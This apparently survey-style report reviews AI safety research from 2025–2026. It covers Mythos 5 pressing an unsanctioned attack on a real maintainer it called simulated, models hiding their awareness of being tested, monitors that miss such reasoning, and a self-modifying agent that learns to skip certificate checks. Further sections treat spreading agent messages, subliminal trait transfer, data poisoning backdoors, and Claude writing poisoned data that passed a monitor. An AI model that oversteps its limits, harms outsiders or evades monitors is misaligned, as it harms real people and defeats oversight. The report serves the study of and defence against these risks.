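Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it believed this, the incident looks more like a mistake than an attack on a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. They started from the agent's summary of its work just before it submitted the change, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without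 internet access. They also asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it went back to the task. Even with 16 pieces of evidence, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When a section in the summary explicitly forbade the attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs.

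A simple factual mistake doesn't explain this pattern well, since the model gave the right answer when asked but did not act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning, in which a model concludes that its plan is acceptable because that is convenient, instead of weighing the evidence properly. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument for the view that the maintainer was simulated, and found none against it.

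One-sided errors could also come from habit. A model trained in many simulated environments might assume it is in another one, even if it isn't making an excuse for its actions. The gap between its answers and its actions is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a direct question may prompt the model to consider something it otherwise ignores. In the replays where models attacked, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

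Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the replays often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, and three others in which Claude models got into real computer systems, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from the letter, and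 Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

Outside researchers disagree about how much the incident reveals. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Mitchell considers the behaviour a familiar kind of reward hacking in a permissive environment, and worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared at several developers. OpenAI agents, for example, were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hobbhahn argued that these companies have billions of dollars of incentive to prevent such behaviour and still haven't managed to.

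Mitchell's point explains why the agent was hacking at all, but not why it continued after concluding, when asked, that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to test whether the behaviour depended on the details of one bad run. They found that other models attempted unsanctioned attacks in a range of similar situations. These were all hacking challenges, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave when asked to repair a billing program.

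Telling error from intent is even harder in ordinary code, where there may be no incriminating messages. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) defines research sabotage as a deliberate action that changes an experiment's main answer. Under this definition, correct code can be sabotage if the researcher tests only methods that are bound to fail. Untidy work and reasonable errors don't count if they don't change the main conclusion. The definition helps auditors decide which flaws matter, but they still have to infer from the record whether those flaws were deliberate.

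Motivated reasoning makes that inference less reliable. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning looks for signs that the agent knows it is doing something wrong. If the agent has convinced itself that its target is fictional, the reasoning looks innocent. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded after one of its own incidents that its monitor would probably have failed to flag Mythos 5 for this reason.

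### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort these results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or worse if it thinks the people around it are simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

The Institute has tried to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Souly and colleagues compared their imitation of Claude Code with records of real use inside the Institute. On ordinary coding jobs, even the best model could tell the two apart only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot because they involved unusually sensitive work. Better simulation can't entirely solve this, since a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever someone gives it an opportunity to undermine AI safety.

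In the second round, all four models could reliably pick out the test scenarios when asked, but they don't always mention it unasked. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed awareness in 11% of interactions. A transcript that never mentions testing is therefore poor evidence that the model believed the scenario was real.

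UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December 2026, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43% for Mythos 5.2, which draws on an examination of the model's internal activity, because considering the possibility isn't the same as acting on it. According to cheema, Opus 5.5 scored 36% and Opus 5 scored 32% on Anthropic's measure. None of these percentages shows whether the models would have behaved worse if they had believed the situation was real.

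The same uncertainty applies to the apparent progress since Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays that Järviniemi and colleagues examined for reasoning about harm. They suspect it improved partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment, which generally led models to hold back. Anthropic and the Institute disagree over whether better training or this awareness made newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

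When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and acted as if that were true. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Before July, a developer might have dismissed an attack in a simulation because the model had said that nothing was real.

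### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has to judge the overall risk from this kind of evidence, and in its August risk report it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the unsanctioned actions at the Institute began ten days later.

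Anthropic bases the rating on more than the limits of its models' covert abilities. It argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do great harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its own alignment tests. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

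Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic is right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities are still limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

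METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not run their own tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusions.

The two organisations therefore agree on the rating but not on how long the reasons for it will last. If good training and effective monitoring keep the risk low, a more capable model could be equally safe as long as both keep pace. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, each new release weakens the case for a low rating, and Anthropic would need better evidence about what its models are inclined to do.

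## Tools and instructions that agents write for later agents

A model with no inclination to sabotage can still write unsafe code if its tools and instructions are unsafe. In 1974, a US Air Force team evaluating the Multics operating system described a version of this problem, in which someone could plant a backdoor in a compiler and the compiler could then pass it on to its own later versions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in a lecture ten years later.

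### Why clean source code is not enough

People can read a program's source code, but they can barely read the executable that a compiler turns it into. The compiler is also a program, and programmers often write it in the language it translates, so an existing copy has to translate the source code of the next one.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes planting two changes in a C compiler. The first made the compiler mistranslate the Unix login program so that it accepted a password Thompson knew as well as the real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so the second made the compiler detect when it was translating its own source and add both changes to the new copy. Once a corrupted copy was in use, Thompson could delete the changes from the source. An engineer could then read every line of the login program and the compiler, find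 nothing wrong, and rebuild both, but the login program would still have a backdoor because the corrupted compiler did the rebuilding. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for compiler tampering from an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's makers say they built it by having it compile its own source. The tester compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler, which produces a new copy of the suspect compiler. The copy's bytes differ from the original's because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job. The tester then uses the copy to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, this second output should match it bit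 for bit.

The test assumes that the second compiler has not been tampered with in a way that affects this particular job, though it can be slow or even malicious in other respects. The compiler under test must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. The tester also needs the genuine source code and a trustworthy way to compare the results. Wheeler proved that the test works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. An attacker could defeat the test by corrupting the second compiler as well, but the tester can choose that compiler after the attack.

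A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that programmers discovered in 2016 was quietly adding data-reporting code to the programs it compiled. The test would not normally catch such code.

Diverse double-compiling doesn't work for coding agents, because there is no exact output to compare. Two agents will write different programs in response to the same request, and one agent may do the same if it gets the request twice. But agents are in one way easier to inspect than compilers, because most of what they pass on, apart from what training has put into the model's weights, is text that a person or another model can read.

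### How an agent rewrites itself

A self-modifying coding agent is the closest equivalent to a compiler that builds its own successor. In the systems described here, the agent rewrites its harness, including its tools and instructions, while the underlying model stays fixed.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent. The agent attempts programming tasks, reads the logs of its attempts and proposes an improvement, such as a better tool for editing files. It then makes that change in its own code, creating a new agent, which the system tests on programming tasks. The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code. It picks the next agent to modify from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

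The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the human-written prompt that told it how to turn its logs into a proposal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing one agent that does the work and another that makes the modifications, and it can edit either of them. Hyperagents gave themselves lasting memory and performance tracking. Their improved methods of self-modification still helped on a different kind of work. People kept control of the scoring and, in the main experiments, of how the system chose which agent to modify.

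A self-modifying agent resembles Thompson's compiler in that each version builds the next. If one version adopts a bad habit as an improvement, later versions inherit it.

### Poisoned practice tasks

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether someone could give an agent such a habit by controlling only the tasks it practises on. They point out that the question also applies outside research systems, since Claude Code has written much of its own later versions, although people review the changes. They tried the attack on three published agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). SICA rewrites its coder's instructions and has three AI reviewers check each proposed change.

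Roesner and Kohno's main experiment concerned website certificates. When a program connects securely to a site, it checks the site's certificate to confirm the site's identity. A program that skips this check still works, but someone who intercepts the connection can pose as the site and read or alter the traffic. Roesner and Kohno wrote five practice tasks that an agent could pass only by skipping the check, which programmers sometimes do legitimately on internal test servers. They also wrote a clean version of each task, which an agent could pass with the check in place.

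Each agent improved itself on one of the two versions. Roesner and Kohno then gave it ten tasks it had not practised on, three times each. These tasks used ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so the agent had no reason to skip the check.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, Hyperagents skipped the check in all 30 solutions after each of two poisoned runs, and in none of the 30 after each of two clean runs. The poisoned runs produced this behavior within five rounds of self-modification. The agent had given itself a standing instruction to turn the check off, and it applied the instruction where doing so made no sense.

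| Agent | Model | Poisoned runs | Held-out solutions that skipped the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 in both |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 in both |
| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 in both |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 in both |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 in both |

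The flaw also appeared in tasks where the connection was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. Hyperagents skipped the check in all 60 solutions to such tasks.

### Where the attack failed

In early trials, the original Darwin Gödel Machine never built the kind of tool that could carry the flaw. Roesner and Kohno got a result only after they rewrote part of its prompt, which an attacker who controlled only the practice tasks could not have done. The original prompt told the agent to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular kinds of task. The agent's developers had included this advice partly to keep it from tailoring itself to the benchmark, and the advice seems to have protected the agent by accident.

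Even with the altered prompt, two of the three models wrote safe code. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 tried to handle the certificate errors safely and never skipped the certificate check by default. In the other two harnesses, however, it skipped the check every time, so a security test of Sonnet 4.5 alone would not have predicted how the agents built on it behaved.

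A benchmark meant to teach agents to plant a backdoor mostly failed. The backdoor appeared in no held-out solutions from the four runs on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine when the practice tasks merely contained it. When the tasks required it, one run with Qwen3.5-397B put it into 12 of 30 held-out solutions, but a second run put it into none. SICA and Hyperagents worked out why they were failing the tasks but did not turn the backdoor into a general rule in the four rounds that Roesner and Kohno tested. Models seem to have treated the backdoor as a quirk of the practice tasks, whereas skipping a certificate check is a familiar shortcut.

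Three other flaws never got beyond early trials. In some cases the model corrected the flaw when it designed a tool. In others the model already made the mistake on clean tasks, so there was nothing to teach. For example, gpt-oss-120b left out a check on who could see restricted records in 6 of 10 clean solutions, so a company using it could have had the flaw in its code without any attacker.

Roesner and Kohno later found two more flaws that carried over at least partly. After practising on tasks that rewarded skipping the signature check on digital tokens, the three agents skipped it in 15 to 43 of 48 held-out solutions, depending on the agent. The other flaw, an unsafe way to load settings files, appeared in all 30 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. SICA used a less dangerous shortcut in 9 of 30 solutions, and Hyperagents did so in 23 of 30.

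These results show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work in practice. Most combinations were run only once or twice, and the harnesses differed in too many ways to isolate what made some of them vulnerable. The practice sets also contained only poisoned tasks, so it is unknown whether a few such tasks in a large, ordinary benchmark would have any effect.

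### Removing the flaw

Thompson's backdoor survived a rebuild from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno tested whether the certificate flaw would also persist by letting one contaminated agent of each kind continue improving itself on different, clean tasks.

| Agent | After clean tasks | After general security tasks | After tasks designed to remove the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
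| SICA | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The figures show how many held-out solutions still skipped the check. Clean tasks made almost no difference, because code without the check passes them just as well. General security tasks did no better, even though Roesner and Kohno had added one about certificates. Only tasks that matched the poison and penalised the flaw had much effect, and a defender would need to know what the poison was to write them. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a milder form of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but sometimes still used the unsafe one.

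Stopping the change before the agent adopts it would be better, but AI review had mixed results. SICA's three reviewers let the harmful instructions through. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three recommended always skipping the check because doing so raised the score. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more limited version, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

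Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer to veto anything that raised a security problem. In the first round it approved the change, reasoning that strict checking would make the agent fail its tests, and half of the held-out solutions were flawed. In the next round it objected, and all the held-out solutions were safe. They suggest that the harness enforce a veto regardless of benchmark scores, which seems sensible because those scores had swayed every reviewer at some point.

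Mentioning security in a task's name worked as a defence against the signature flaw but was unreliable against the certificate flaw. Hyperagents still skipped the certificate check on a task called "secure_fetch". Using a more capable model isn't a dependable defence either. In early trials, Sonnet 4.5 was more susceptible because it searched a project's history and picked up the flawed code from the reference answers it found. The researchers removed the history before the main experiments.

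The contaminated agents turned off the certificate check openly, so ordinary code-scanning software or a person reading the agents' instructions could have found the problem. Reading the source would not have helped with Thompson's compiler. But a subtler flaw would be harder to spot, and a company that lets agents improve themselves to save its engineers' time may have no one reading the results.

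### Tools copied from a shared library

Flaws can also spread between agents that never change their own instructions. Some coding agents keep a library of tools they have written and look up similar ones to imitate when they need a new tool. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted tools with hidden malicious code in such libraries and tested six models on 153 programming tasks. Agents copied the malicious code into a new tool on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted.

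Deleting the planted tools often came too late to stop the code from spreading. Three of the six models kept copying it from earlier copies, and Qwen3, one of the three, still wrote malicious tools on 68% of tasks in the fifth round. A blocklist of known malicious tools doesn't catch these copies, because each agent chooses a new name for its tool.

Wu and colleagues designed the planted tools to encourage copying, so the headline rates don't estimate how often copying happens by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the malicious code on 41.8% of tasks with that encouragement and 11.1% without it. Malicious tools are also rare outside experiments. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 published skills that found 157 deliberately malicious ones.

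A fixed instruction that discouraged this kind of copying cut the rate to 6.7% or less, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. It took far fewer resources than retraining a model, but Wu and colleagues warn that its effect varies by model and that agents don't come with it by default. They recommend also quarantining new tools until they pass a separate check.

Harm can arise without an attacker. Wu and colleagues cite research in which self-improving agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests and built insecure tools through ordinary reuse. This resembles the copying of weak patterns that Lopopolo saw at OpenAI, but here the copying weakened security as well as quality.

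### Instructions in files and memory

Documentation and notes can change what a later agent does, even though the computer doesn't execute them as it does tools. A language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as text, so it may follow a sentence in a file as if its user had written it. The note "refunds need no approval" in the billing program's documentation could lead an agent to write code that issues refunds without approval, whether the note is a company policy, an earlier agent's mistake or an attacker's addition.

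The format for skills makes it easy to confuse data with instructions because, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains, it defines no separation between them. The paper cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 referred agents to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those 17,822 had 6.7 million installations. Checking the skill itself would often not have been enough, because the outside sources could also contain harmful instructions.

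Agents' memories can carry instructions too. Chu surveyed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that covered threats that build up across sessions. Four months later, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested one such threat: messages that ask each agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action, save the message and pass it on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them tried to spread such a message to the others. In another, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings, so a message survived only if an agent wrote it down.

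Some harnesses load a particular file into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every session. Agents that had saved a message in this file passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. The second group failed mostly because they didn't try to spread the message at the next meeting.

Susceptibility also varied widely between models. In the coding project, a message that called for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the paired meetings, where some messages called for a specific action, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 deleted the message from its own file and warned the other agent.

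Agents that adopted the harmful messages often discussed converting or shutting out agents that had not adopted them. This looks like collusion, and it started from a message that people gave to a single agent. But seriously harmful actions were rare, and harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as an appeal to protect whales.

A short warning about ideas that spread themselves made agents almost completely immune to them. Some of the warned agents persuaded others to delete the message. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread a message than idle ones, often because they got distracted and forgot it. The messages mostly failed to spread through posts on a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no message that had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. They describe the risk as "real but currently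 limited".

### If a model supplied the poison

In all of these experiments, people chose the harmful material and put it in place, although models did some of the work. Claude Code wrote Roesner and Kohno's benchmark code under a researcher's direction, and the model Kimi K2.5 drafted and revised the messages for Papadopoulos and colleagues. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that some agents will accept and pass on harmful material, but they don't show that a model would choose to supply it.

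A model that did choose to pass on a harmful change would have easier access to its successors than the attacker Roesner and Kohno imagine. A self-modifying agent already writes its successors' tools and instructions, so it wouldn't need to influence them through practice tasks. The scoring might not filter out the change either, since the certificate flaw survived repeated rounds of clean tasks.

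A new session doesn't remember the previous one's intentions, so a plan that depended on later sessions would have to be in a file that a reviewer might read, unless it was in the model's weights. The plan could also change as agents passed it on. When agents retold messages in their own words, some messages kept spreading but lost their original point. A plea for AI rights, for example, turned into a general promise to treat other minds seriously. The next agent might also refuse to continue the plan, as Opus 4.7 did every time Kirk and colleagues gave it a history of sabotage to continue.

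It would also be harder to establish what had happened if the model itself was the source. When a person poisons a benchmark, investigators can look for the poisoned tasks and rerun the agent without them. With a model, they might have only its logs and the instructions it wrote, which might not show whether it meant harm or had drawn too broad a lesson from its tests. Too broad a lesson is enough to explain everything Roesner and Kohno observed.

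At least one model has tried something related without being told to. During UK AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 left hidden instructions for coding assistants, though apparently not to shape later agents. Roesner and Kohno's clean runs provide a little evidence in the other direction. In eight of these runs, across three agents and three models, none of the 240 held-out solutions skipped the certificate check. That makes a strong tendency to plant this flaw unlikely, but it doesn't rule out rarer sabotage or other flaws.

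## Training data written by one model for another

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so one model's output can change another even if the two never exchange a message. Engineers can't delete what a model learns in training the way they can delete a harmful instruction they find in an agent's files, like the one about certificates in Roesner and Kohno's experiments, because what it learns is spread across weights that nobody can read like a document.

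### Why developers train models on other models' output

In distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's answers to many prompts and trains a student model to imitate them. This usually costs much less than paying people to write examples, and a small student can acquire much of a large teacher's skill. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers, such as DeepSeek and Kimi, distil several specialised models into one. Models also grade other models' answers during reinforcement learning.

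Developers often start the student from weights derived from the teacher's, because this improves the result, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The two models are then closely related before the student trains on any of the teacher's answers.

Developers screen their teachers' data for faults, for example by deleting answers that contain unsafe code. But since 2025, researchers have found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data in which no example shows that trait.

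### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which includes the owl experiment that Banerjee cites. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on what was left. The student also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning too, though numbers gave the strongest results.

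Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment on open models and measured the effect for several animals. For each student, they collected 10,000 number lists and discarded any that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that had a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers with Cloud and colleagues' training settings and in 50.4% with the best of the other settings. A preference for dolphins did not transfer.

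Researchers use favourite animals because they are harmless and easy to count, but more serious traits can also transfer. Clarke and colleagues cite separate work in which students acquired capabilities, backdoors and a tendency to hack during agentic tasks. In one of their own experiments, they trained students on a mix of number lists from a misaligned teacher and other number lists. When a prompt contained a trigger, the students gave misaligned answers up to 33.6% or 74.6% of the time, depending on which model had written the other lists.

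Sometimes the student acquires a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often became more likely to name colours related to the teacher's. A developer who checked only for the teacher's known trait could miss this.

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student without writing anything the student reads. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model only scored the student's answers, and the student still acquired the judge's preference. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the differences between judges' scores. A company that uses one model to grade another during training could therefore pass on a trait even if it never trains on the grader's text.

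### Why imitation carries the trait along

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. Suppose a student and a teacher start with the same weights, and further training changes the teacher slightly. The student then takes one small training step towards matching the teacher's output on data about any subject. Under the theorem, this step cannot point away from the change in the teacher's weights. If that change affects the teacher's output on the data, the step points partly in the same direction.

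A model with two weights shows how this works. It multiplies each weight by the matching input number and adds the results, so with weights (1, 1) it outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). The student and the teacher both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher's to (1, 1).

The student trains only on the input (1, 0), for which the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½ × (0 − 1)² = 0.5. Its slope is −1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. A step of size 0.5 against that slope moves the student's weights to (0.5, 0).

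| Input | Teacher's answer | Student before the step | Student after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), used in training | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1), never seen | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1), never seen | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the input (1, 1), which wasn't in its training data, the student's answer has moved from 0 to 0.5, towards the teacher's 2. To compare the directions of the two models' weight changes, we can multiply them weight by weight and add the results: 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. With this measure of error, the total always equals the step size times the square of the gap between the two models' answers. A square can't be negative, so the student can't move in the opposite direction.

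In the last row of the table, the two models agree on (1, −1) before the step and disagree after it. The theorem concerns the overall direction of the change in the weights and doesn't guarantee that the student will imitate the teacher on every question.

The shared start also matters. If the student had started at (2, 0), it would already have given the teacher's answer of 2 on (1, 1). The same training step would have moved it to (1.5, 0) and changed its answer to 1.5, further from the teacher's. The training data must reflect the teacher's change too. If training had moved the teacher to (0, 1) instead, the teacher would still answer 0 on the input (1, 0), and a student starting at (0, 0) would learn nothing from that example.

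Real training takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. In the two-weight example, more training on (1, 0) would take the student to (1, 0) but never to (1, 1), so its answer on (1, 1) would level off at 1. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* studied longer training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and attributed the transfer to alignment that lasted many steps.

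For language models, Blank and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a roughly constant direction. That shift slightly affects everything the model writes, including lists of numbers, and a student trained to reproduce the lists learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations but kept its instructions, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Their account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of the animals they tested, adding the corresponding direction to a model's activations did not change its stated preference, and students did not acquire those preferences.

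This would also explain why the teacher and student generally need to be related. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so number lists that shift one model towards cats may have no such effect on another.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Like most researchers in this area, they fine-tune open models with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

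Whether the trait appeared also depended on the student's system prompt. One student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. This makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in practice, since a deployed model often runs under different instructions from those in its training. But it also makes the trait easy to miss, because a tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that the student had no special interest in wolves.

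The evidence on training all the weights is mixed. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. Clarke and colleagues transferred a trait when they trained all the weights of a small Gemma model, but in most runs it disappeared as training went on. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. So it is still unclear how much of the effect would remain in the large training runs that produce a new commercial model.

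Subliminal learning is a form of contamination, since the teacher passes on the trait just by producing the data it was asked for. A model trying to pass on a trait would have little control over the result, because the developer chooses the student's base model, the training method and the system prompt, and any of these can stop the transfer. None of these studies observed a model trying to exploit the effect on its own initiative.

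### Poisoned data

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from ordinary text that someone has poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), regardless of how much clean data they trained on. If it also holds for larger models, a developer can't rely on the size of its training data to dilute a small number of bad documents.

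Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, and that users could afterwards get past the model's safety restrictions. One person did this deliberately, whereas nobody had planned the backdoor in the Grok 4 case.

The consequences are more serious when the model is an agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor survived. With one kind of trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With another kind, the figure was 10.5%. Without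 a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

At a share of 0.1%, this attack used about 100 million tokens, far more text than 250 documents. The largest model sometimes still produced the command when the researchers cut the share to one part in 200,000. Success rose with model size, but the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger, and whether the trend continues in them is an open question.

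An attacker can also fine-tune an existing model and publish the result for others to download. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report for Microsoft, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (2026), in which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues put backdoors into two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and ran them in three coding harnesses. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The poisoned models could also outperform clean versions on standard tests, which would give users a reason to choose them.

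In all these cases, people designed the poisoned data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, working at Anthropic, told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those the company uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

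The experiment shows that a current model can write data that damages another model and gets past a realistic monitor. It doesn't show that Claude would do so unasked, and UK AISI's tests for unprompted sabotage did not cover data poisoning. Claude also had advantages that a model writing data in secret might lack, since it could practise against the monitor and try repeatedly. The monitor is one of several defences Anthropic uses, and Anthropic never deployed the models from the experiment.

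### When clean data strengthens the poison

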